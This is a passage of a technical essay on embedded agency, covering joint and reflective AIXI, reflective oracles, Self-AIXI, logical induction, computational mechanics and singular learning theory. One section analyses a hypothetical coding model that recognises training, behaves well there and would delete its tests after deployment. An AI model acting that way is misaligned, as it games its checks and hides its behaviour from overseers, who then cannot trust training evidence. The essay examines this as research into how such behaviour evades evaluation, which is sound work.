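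Wyeth and Hutter then show that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. They use a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. If an adversary chooses the odd bits using the Solomonoff predictor's own forecasts, the predictor may never fully learn the pattern, and its probability for the correct bit stays below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many even positions. When the actions are the odd bits and the percepts are the even ones, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the true percepts falls to zero.

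Standard AIXI avoids this problem. "The percept equals the action" is one of its hypotheses, so the probability AIXI gives to the true percepts never falls below a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, that rule is only part of a hypothesis, because a complete hypothesis must also predict the actions.

Joint AIXI goes wrong because it keeps expecting the sequence to end, even after it has stopped expecting the wrong bit. Solomonoff's hypotheses include programs that stop printing, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability that the sequence ends. Normalization repairs this by dividing each bit's probability by their sum. For example, if the predictor gives 0.6 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalization raises the correct bit's probability to 0.98. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized predictor learns the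 pattern, even when an adversary chooses the odd bits, so the original predictor must also stop expecting the wrong bit.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this repair to every deterministic environment that AIXI's hypotheses cover. Whatever actions the agent takes, the probability that the normalized model assigns to the next percept approaches 1, as long as the history never ends. They have no bound on how long this takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is still open. A drawback of the repair is that the normalized model assigns zero probability to the history ending, which is the nearest thing in this formalism to the agent's death.

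None of these results covers the actions that joint AIXI would choose for itself. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because joint AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees don't apply to that policy. Joint AIXI might never take the actions that mislead it. No one has proved whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

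### How a reflective oracle works

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with computability and contradiction together. Programs can query a reflective oracle about other programs that use the same oracle, and the oracle can answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

1. A program may toss coins and query the oracle. Given a history, it prints 1 with some probability, prints 0 with some probability, and may run forever.
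2. A query consists of a program, a history and a threshold $p$. It asks whether the program prints 1 after that history with probability greater than $p$. The program in the query may be the one that sends it.
3. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed chance of yes.
4. If the program may run forever, the oracle divides that missing probability between 0 and 1 and answers according to the result.

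The hardest case is a program designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It queries whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then prints 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always print 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability one half. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly one half, the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

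If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time, so that the program printed 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle always has such an answer, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains in its account of the proof that reflective oracles exist.

A program can use the oracle to find any forecast as accurately as it likes. It queries whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the range to a width of less than 1/1000. The oracle randomizes only when the threshold equals the probability, and either answer then keeps the probability at the edge of the remaining range.

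Programs with a reflective oracle can calculate each other's forecasts, and one such program can combine all these forecasts into a universal mixture that gives shorter programs more weight. This mixture is the ideal predictor, and because it is itself a program with the same oracle, it is one of its own hypotheses. Reflective AIXI plans its actions with such a mixture. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain several reflective AIXIs, provided that a program with the oracle can run the rest of the world.

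The oracle avoids contradiction partly by limiting how the world can respond. A petrol station owner who always orders fuel on hearing a forecast of exactly one half still makes every forecast wrong. But no program with a reflective oracle can behave like him, because it can't reliably tell a probability of exactly one half from one very close to it. It can only query the oracle, which may answer at random.

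The theory of reflective oracles also does not determine which self-fulfilling forecast comes true. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own output will probably be 1, and print 1 exactly when the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes to this query is consistent, as is one that always answers no or one that answers yes half the time. The bank run example had the same structure, with three forecasts that would each come true if published. Each reflective oracle fixes one of the possibilities in every such case, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one oracle to another.

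Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can approach their answers over time. A program can therefore approach reflective AIXI's behaviour, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it doesn't overcome the obstacle of size. They consider this assumption a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own computing.

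### Learning one part of a world

Reflective oracles also help with the copying environment. Kusum studies rules that predict some bits of a sequence and leave the others open, such as "each percept equals the last action", which predicts the percepts but not the actions. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule of this kind, however the other bits arise, even if an adversary chooses them using the predictor's own forecasts.

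The proof compares the predictor with a patched hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The two therefore have the same loss on the actions, and any difference in their total loss comes from the percepts. The patched hypothesis is a program with the same oracle, so it is among the predictor's hypotheses. This means the predictor's total loss can exceed that of the patched hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits, equal to the length of a description of the rule plus a constant. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor has no such guarantee, because a hypothesis that copies its forecasts is generally too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses.

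If the rule and the constant together take 100 bits, the predictor's total loss on the percepts is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Each time the predictor gives the correct percept a probability below 0.9, it adds at least 0.152 bits to that loss, so this can happen at most 657 times.

The theorem also covers rules with noise, such as a percept that matches the action 90 per cent of the time, and rules that only give a range for the probability. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's forecast at step $t$ and the range that the rule allows. For every source that obeys the rule,

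$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big] \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and $C$ is the constant. With a total of 100 bits again, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is less than 3,500. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalized Solomonoff predictor could learn noisy rules. Kusum answers this for the reflective predictor, but not for theirs.

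For an agent, this guarantee covers the percepts that follow the actions it takes, but not those that would have followed the actions it rejects.

### Agents that predict themselves and each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same tools to build a general theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. Its hypotheses are "universes", which assign probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The weighted mixture $\rho$ of all universes gives the agent a self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, which predicts its own next action, and an environment model, $\rho(e\mid h,a)$, which predicts the next percept after an action. The agent chooses actions by planning with the environment model, so it is an evidential agent like joint AIXI.

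If the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, both models become accurate along the history that actually occurs. But the true universe depends on the agent's prior, because an agent with a different prior would act differently, and its actions are part of the universe. Standard AIXI's environment doesn't depend on its prior in this way. To guarantee that the true universe is among the hypotheses, we need to find a class of universes that includes every agent that reasons with that same class.

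Reflective oracles provide one such class. The paper also introduces the reflective universal inductor and proves that it exists. The inductor is a mixture over programs that can query its forecasts.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What programs can query | The output probabilities of any program with the oracle | The forecasts of one universal mixture |
| Probability that a program never answers | The oracle divides it between 0 and 1 arbitrarily | The mixture leaves it out |
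| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Agents' planning | Can have an unlimited horizon | Approximate, with a finite number of steps |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original idea, because programs that never answer don't affect its forecasts. But the existence proof requires each program to set a limit on its queries for each bit before making any, so agents that use the inductor can plan only approximately.

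Both constructions deal with the infinite regress of agents predicting each other. If you and I are each predicting what the other will do, I seem to need a model of your model of my model, and so on without end. The hypotheses of an agent with a reflective inductor include universes in which other agents use the same inductor, and the inductor's forecasts are consistent with how those agents use them, so the agent doesn't simulate these levels one by one.

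This changes how the agents behave towards each other. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other earns 0. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because it earns more whatever the other player does. But suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's, and believes they will make the same choice with probability $s$. It then expects $3s$ from cooperating and $5 - 4s$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

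A learner that prefers simple hypotheses is more likely to form such beliefs. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, but one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The paper proves that with a Solomonoff prior, some policies and environments have arbitrarily strong links of this kind, whichever programming language one uses to measure description length.

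The agents' long-run behaviour approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. These beliefs may be false about actions that no agent takes. Two agents that always cooperate never see what would happen if one defected, so each may keep believing that the other would defect too. This reasoning can be trusted only if the agents really are alike. It justifies cooperating with an exact copy, but in the driving example it made an icy road look safe.

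### Self-AIXI, agents on a tape and logical induction

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them in full. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. At each step, it chooses the action that looks best if it then behaves as its self-model predicts. Percepts update only its beliefs about the environment, and actions update only its beliefs about its policy, so Self-AIXI models itself, but not as part of the world.

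The main obstacle for Self-AIXI is computability. Catt and colleagues showed that it approaches AIXI's behaviour under certain conditions, one of which is that the class of policies it considers includes its own. They didn't construct such a class, but reflective oracles and the reflective inductor both provide one.

Even then, Self-AIXI may never learn to act well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for some environments and some choices of the Solomonoff prior, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches the behaviour that is best by its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. This happens because the agent can't test its forecasts of its own behaviour after actions it doesn't take. A chess program might reject a good opening because it expects to blunder afterwards, and since it never plays the opening, it never finds out otherwise.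 Agents that keep extending how far ahead they plan avoid the problem.

The obstacle of size is central to the space-time embedded agents that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012. In their most extreme version, the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The agent is therefore part of its world, and the world can overwrite it, as the anvil would. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

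Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, weakens the requirement of ideal forecasts enough for a program to meet it. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes more. If these probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at bounded risk. The inductor can also assign probabilities to claims about its own forecasts. If each day's claim is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 0.3 that day, the inductor's probabilities approach 0.3. It has no oracle to randomize at 0.3, so each forecast lies slightly above or below it.

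Logical inductors and Kusum's reflective predictor both have guarantees of calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Kusum proves this on every sequence, for each range of probabilities that the predictor uses often enough. The predictor sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast, while a logical inductor may wait a long time to learn whether a claim is true.

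### Who can run the epsilon-machine?

Computational mechanics does not require a predictor to be among its own hypotheses. The causal states depend only on the probabilities of the process, so the epsilon-machine of a joint process exists even if no part of the process can compute it. The three-state controller, for example, was too small to hold the model of its own exchange.

The theory does measure the size obstacle exactly. To predict the whole exchange as well as possible, a part of it needs at least as many memory states as the exchange has causal states. The conversation that produces the golden mean process has two causal states, so one speaker could predict the whole conversation as well as possible by remembering the last symbol. If an exchange has infinitely many causal states, no part with finitely many memory states can do this.

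Statistical complexity does not measure whether a forecast is computable. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is an uncomputable number. Each toss is independent of the others, so the epsilon-machine has one state and its statistical complexity is zero, but no program can print its forecast to every decimal place.

A contradiction arises only if the forecasts that enter the process must match those of its own epsilon-machine. The presenter who announced yesterday's outcome was always wrong, but the joint process still had a correct epsilon-machine. A counterpart to the reflective oracle would also require the announcements to match the machine's forecasts.

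A small example shows what this would involve. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ of a 1 whenever the golden mean process is in its free state. The process draws a guess from the forecast, which is 1 with probability $p$, and then produces the opposite of its guess with probability 3/4. The probability of a 1 is therefore

$$\tfrac14 p + \tfrac34(1-p) = \tfrac34 - \tfrac12 p,$$

and the only announcement that comes true is $p = 1/2$. With that announcement, the process is the ordinary golden mean process, and its epsilon-machine gives the forecasts that the forecaster announces.

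A general theory would have to find a consistent forecast for every causal state at once. The states could change with the forecasts, because announcements that depend on the past can add memory to the process. If the process responded abruptly when a forecast crossed some threshold, the theory would also need something like the oracle's coin toss. Computational mechanics has no established theorem on when machines with consistent forecasts exist. The closest work is probably by Baltieri and Ehrlich and their colleagues on joint processes, but in their models the modeller's forecasts never affect the process.

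### A network inside its own world

Singular learning theory studies the predictions a neural network can make with a fixed number of weights. Suppose the petrol station owner feeds a network's forecast into his ordering system. To predict whether the station will run dry, the network would need a setting of its weights that reproduces both its own calculation and the owner's. In general, it has too few weights to do this, so the truth isn't among its hypotheses.

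There are exceptions, because realizability depends on what the learner observes as well as on what the world contains. The radio presenter's model has a single parameter, the probability that the petrol station runs dry. One number can't describe her town, which contains her, her listeners and their cars. But she observes only whether the station runs dry each day, and if her announcement stays the same, these observations behave like flips of a biased coin. Her model includes every possible bias, so the truth is among her hypotheses whatever she announces. If she announces 0.4, the true probability is also 0.4.

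When a network is too small to represent the source exactly, singular learning theory can still describe how it learns the best approximation, provided that the source stays fixed and the variance condition holds. By contrast, reflective AIXI includes the world that contains it among its hypotheses, but no physical computer can run it.

The nearest equivalent of a reflective oracle in this setting is a performatively stable model. If the truth is also realizable on the data that such a model causes, the model's forecasts are correct even after the world has responded to them. But Perdomo and colleagues' theorem that retraining converges to a stable model doesn't directly cover neural networks.

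Singular models also make it harder to prove that a stable point exists. The proof for reflective oracles uses a fixed-point theorem of the kind game theorists use for Nash equilibria. Such theorems allow a problem to have several acceptable answers, but only if the average of any two is also acceptable. A reflective oracle meets this condition because any probability of answering yes is allowed at the boundary. The best weights of a singular model often don't meet it. In the product model, which predicts $w_1w_2x$, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have the lowest possible loss, but their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, has an excess loss of 1/16.

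Looking for a fixed point among predictions instead of weights sometimes avoids this, since all the best weights in the product model make the same prediction. But the learning coefficient depends on how the weights are arranged, so a fixed point among predictions doesn't determine it. No published work seems to combine singular learning theory with reflective oracles.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* informally suggests that a transformer trained on records of agents that predict each other is a practical analogue of a reflective inductor. The transformer produces a forecast directly, without working through endless levels of "I predict that you predict". But the inductor is consistent by construction with the agents that consult it, and training on stored records doesn't ensure this. If the recorded agents had no access to the transformer's forecasts, the records don't show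 how they would behave with access.

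## Is leaving the learner outside a defect or a division of labour?

Neither singular learning theory nor computational mechanics has a general account of a learner that predicts itself and changes its world by doing so. Whether this is a defect depends on what the theories are for. A theory for outside observers may be enough for a researcher inspecting a trained network, but an agent that has to act inside its own world may need something else. The boldest claims for the two theories come mostly from enthusiasts rather than from the people who develop them.

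### What the developers want to explain

According to its founding statement, *announcing timaeus*, the research organization Timaeus aims to advance AI alignment through mathematics and the sciences. It began with singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network as it trains, and planned to use the results to design tests of AI systems.

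One of its founders, Jesse Hoogland, compares AI to the steam engine in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025). People needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters, and he thinks AI needs the same. He wants a theory that connects a model's training data to its internal structure and so predicts how the model will generalize.

Another founder, Daniel Murfet, argues in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that the assumptions of the older theory fail for neural networks, so anyone who wants a deep Bayesian theory of how networks learn must prove theorems as general as those of singular learning theory. This is a claim about learning, not agency. People at Timaeus also hope the theory will help describe the structure of agents, but that work has only just begun.

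Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to apply computational mechanics to neural networks. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers says that people argue about the probability of an AI disaster without knowing what the possible outcomes are, and he hopes that better understanding will lead to better decisions. Shai gives the example of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a network's activity into separate features. These tools have no rigorous benchmark because nobody knows what the correct features are, and a theory of what a network should represent could supply one.

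The interviewer, Daniel Filan, then asked about systems that act on the world. Riechers called the existing work on agents, including epsilon-transducers, basically preliminary. Shai said that one of the questions still to be worked on was what it means for an agent to have a model of itself. The 2026 papers on joint processes and feedback have since developed the transducer theory a good deal, but they don't answer that question.

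### What enthusiasts hope for

Embedded agency is part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they should reason. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel connects this field with both theories. In *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies*, he describes himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train" and recommends singular learning theory as the correct way to understand why neural networks don't overfit as classical theory predicts. He also introduced Riechers to the idea of applying computational mechanics to AI safety, telling him it was the answer. Riechers disagreed because he thought the theory was about dynamics and transformers had none, and he changed his mind only after they discussed how a transformer's state changes along its input.

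The most quoted claim about transducers is a prediction from a forum comment that reports no results. The comment was a reply to notes on computational mechanics by the researcher Dalcy, which appear with *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*. The commenter called the "still-underdeveloped" theory of epsilon-transducers "the most promising lens on agent foundations" and said it would probably be where computational mechanics had its largest impact. The commenter also suspected that building epsilon-machines for realistic data is computationally intractable, and that extending Crutchfield's 1994 programme would take completely different methods.

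Singular learning theory has attracted similar hopes. In the dialogue *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, one participant asks the other about his vision of a programme that would grow out of it into "a theory of learning agents". The questioner also admits not understanding why people find the theory's phase transitions exciting.

Demski, Garrabrant and John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, don't seem to have published a judgement of either theory. Vanessa Kosoy's link between embedded agency and non-realizability bears on both theories but isn't a judgement of them. Cole Wyeth, who proved the joint AIXI results with Hutter, discusses the whole field in *We are confused about agency* without mentioning either theory. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms. He expects different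 paradigms to suit different aspects of agency and doubts that bounded agents have one clean theory. If he is right, a theory isn't defective just because it covers only trained networks or only prediction.

### What an outsider can do

An outside researcher can do things that the network under study can't, such as copying the network, changing the copy's weights slightly, and running both versions to compare them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Hoogland and Murfet describe how a model can change internally while its behaviour stays the same, so someone watching only its behaviour would miss the change.

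Some work in agent foundations also takes the outsider's position. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes the huge systems of equations that biologists use to model cells. He says the system seems to be pursuing something, but nobody has a good way to get from the equations to what it is trying to do or how it models its world. He compares this to looking inside a neural network. Similarly, in Demski and Garrabrant's problem of robust delegation, Emmy builds a successor more intelligent than herself and needs to understand it from outside.

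Recent work on transducers is also meant for people studying a learner from outside. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) develops a method for breaking a large transducer that models a world into smaller, interacting ones without losing predictive power, so that people can interpret world models more easily. In its research agenda, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants theorists to predict how sensitive a model's weights are to its training data. It hopes that such methods could prevent adversarial behaviour and collusion during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the learner's behaviour determines its data.

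### Embedding without self-reference

A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, proposes studying embedding from outside, separately from self-reference. An agent that asks whether it exists in its own model of the world can end up reasoning in circles. Someone outside the agent, with descriptions of both the agent and the world, can check whether the world contains the agent without this circularity.

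The post describes the agent $A$ and the world $M$ as Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers with a finite list of internal states and a tape of symbols. In the strictest definition, $M$ contains $A$ if each state of $A$ can be matched with a state of $M$ so that, whenever $A$ would read a symbol, write another and move along the tape, $M$ does the same and goes to a state that matches $A$'s next state.

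This definition forces the world to stop while the agent thinks, because $M$ must carry out all of $A$'s steps in a row. A looser definition lets $M$ take other steps in between, so the rest of the world can change while the agent is deciding. On some routes the agent may never finish, for example because an anvil lands on it. Both definitions give a meaning to "contain", which Soares found missing from naturalized induction.

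One limit of these definitions is that the match depends on how the agent's program is written, so a world that runs a different program with the same behaviour doesn't count. If any program that computes the same function counts, no general procedure can decide whether a world contains the agent. The definitions also require $M$ to have suitable states but not to reach them, so a world could count as containing an agent that never runs.

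This test starts with a particular agent, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues start with a record of behaviour and find that it can always be split into two agents. A researcher with a network's weights has the program itself and can avoid that ambiguity.

The separation works only while the agent doesn't learn the answer. The controller with the hidden bit changed its process as soon as it used a forecast of its own behaviour. A laboratory can usually keep its findings from a frozen copy of a network, but if it publishes them, later models may train on them.

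### When the system reasons about its training

Elliott and colleagues' extension of singular learning theory places the learner outside its data, but it can still represent a coding model that works out from its instructions that it is in training and behaves differently as a result. The model's reasoning is a computation on its weights and inputs, so it is already part of the policy $\pi_w$, and nothing in the equations requires the policy to be unaware of training.

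The difficulty comes from what such a model avoids doing. Suppose that its ordinary solutions have a regret of 1, that deleting the tests its code must pass would have a regret of 5, and that it never deletes them during training. We then use the training data to estimate the regret of another policy, which deletes the tests with probability $d$ and otherwise gives the ordinary solution. Every recorded trajectory gets the weight $1-d$, so the estimated regret is $1-d$, but the true regret is $(1-d) + 5d = 1 + 4d$. A policy that always deletes the tests has an estimated regret of zero, because the data contain no deletions.

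Reweighted data gives no information about actions the old policy never took, so using it to score them is a misuse of the method, not a flaw in the theorem. But a system that reasons about its training can create this gap in the data. An outsider can partly fill it by running altered copies of the system, some of which will delete the tests. If the copies also recognize training and behave well there, running them in training won't help. Two policies that differ only after deployment have the same regret on every training run, so the theory can rank them only by their learning coefficients.

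The objection that a model's behaviour shapes its later data is stronger, but it doesn't always defeat an outside theory. Suppose there are two solutions, A and B, and B's learning coefficient is 5 higher than A's. Each model trains from scratch on 10,000 samples drawn from a world that has responded to the previous model. After A is deployed, B's loss on the new data is 0.01 lower than A's. After B is deployed, people adapt, and its advantage shrinks to 0.002.

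| Previous model | B's gain in fit | B's extra cost ($5\log n$) | Solution that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 46 | B |
| B | 20 | 46 | A |

The series therefore alternates between A and B, and the posterior odds are more than a billion to one each time. The free energy formula describes every run correctly but does not predict the cycle by itself. Someone who also knew how people respond to each model could predict the cycle by applying the formula run by run. That extra knowledge is about people, so leaving it out of a theory of learning is a reasonable division of labour here.

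Researchers could test this by training a series of small networks in a simulated world that responds to each one, measuring the responses, and checking whether the run-by-run predictions match the series. If they still matched when the world responded strongly, leaving the learner outside would lose little. If the world responded during a run, the source would no longer be fixed and the run-by-run predictions would probably fail, which would support the view that leaving the learner outside is a defect.

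A critic in the discussion under Wyeth's essay raises another problem, which no amount of data on past runs would solve. The critic argues that people can't understand anything important in a mind without understanding minds in general, because a mind that can modify itself may not keep the parts they have studied. A learning coefficient measures how training treats a solution, but not whether a system that could edit its own weights would keep that solution.

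The critic was answering Wyeth, who had argued that designing one thing that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing works. Programmers, for example, can write verifiable programs even though they can't verify every program. Wyeth would rather study trust directly than hope that a theory of minds will explain it. His approach helps if people can choose a design they understand, but it helps less with a network that training has already produced, which is what Timaeus and Simplex study.

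### Are the subjects different?

Another possibility is that the two theories and the work on embedded agency address different questions. Demski and Garrabrant mostly ask how an agent inside the world should reason. Singular learning theory describes what learning produces, and computational mechanics describes what optimal prediction requires. A theory of what training produces could be complete without an account of how an agent should reason.

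*Formalising the intentional stance* (2024) defines bounded rationality from outside the system. A limited system counts as rational if it does as well as possible among systems with the same limits. Suppose a machine can only press the same button every time. On the first press, button A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B never does. On the second, B succeeds with probability 0.3 and A never does. The best such machine always presses A. But if the first press fails, a machine that always presses B would do better on the second, so the A machine is no longer the best of its kind for the remaining press.

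The paper proves that this can't happen when a system is optimal among all transducers, and it gives a condition under which limited systems avoid it too. An outsider can call the button machine rational because they are judging its whole policy. An agent in the machine's position would need to know what to press now, and if it could act on the answer, it would no longer have the machine's limits.

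The subjects do overlap, however. The notion of a ratifiable policy comes from decision theory, which studies how agents should choose, but Bell and colleagues used it to describe which policies reinforcement learners can end up with after training.

Agent foundations also includes selection theorems, which describe what any successful agent must be like. Dalcy points out that most of them cover only behaviour. A coherence theorem, for example, shows that an agent obeying certain axioms acts as though it maximized some quantity, but not that it represents this quantity anywhere. Singular learning theory starts with a function with parameters, so it can also cover structure. Dalcy concedes that this depends on an unproven link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

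A commenter in the same thread offers a version for computational mechanics. An agent that predicts optimally, and whose reward depends only on prediction, must contain the mixed-state presentation, the machine that tracks an observer's beliefs. This is right in that the agent must distinguish pasts that call for different forecasts, but it needn't store its beliefs between steps, since a transformer can recompute them from the text in its context. The commenter adds that nobody has yet worked out a version for transducers.

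Such a version would be the best evidence that these theories continue agent foundations, particularly if it showed that an agent must also track its own future actions to do well in a world that responds to it. Researchers could then look for this self-model in trained networks, as Shai and his colleagues looked for the fractal. If optimal agents turned out not to need a self-model, there would be a stronger case for treating these theories and agent foundations as separate subjects.
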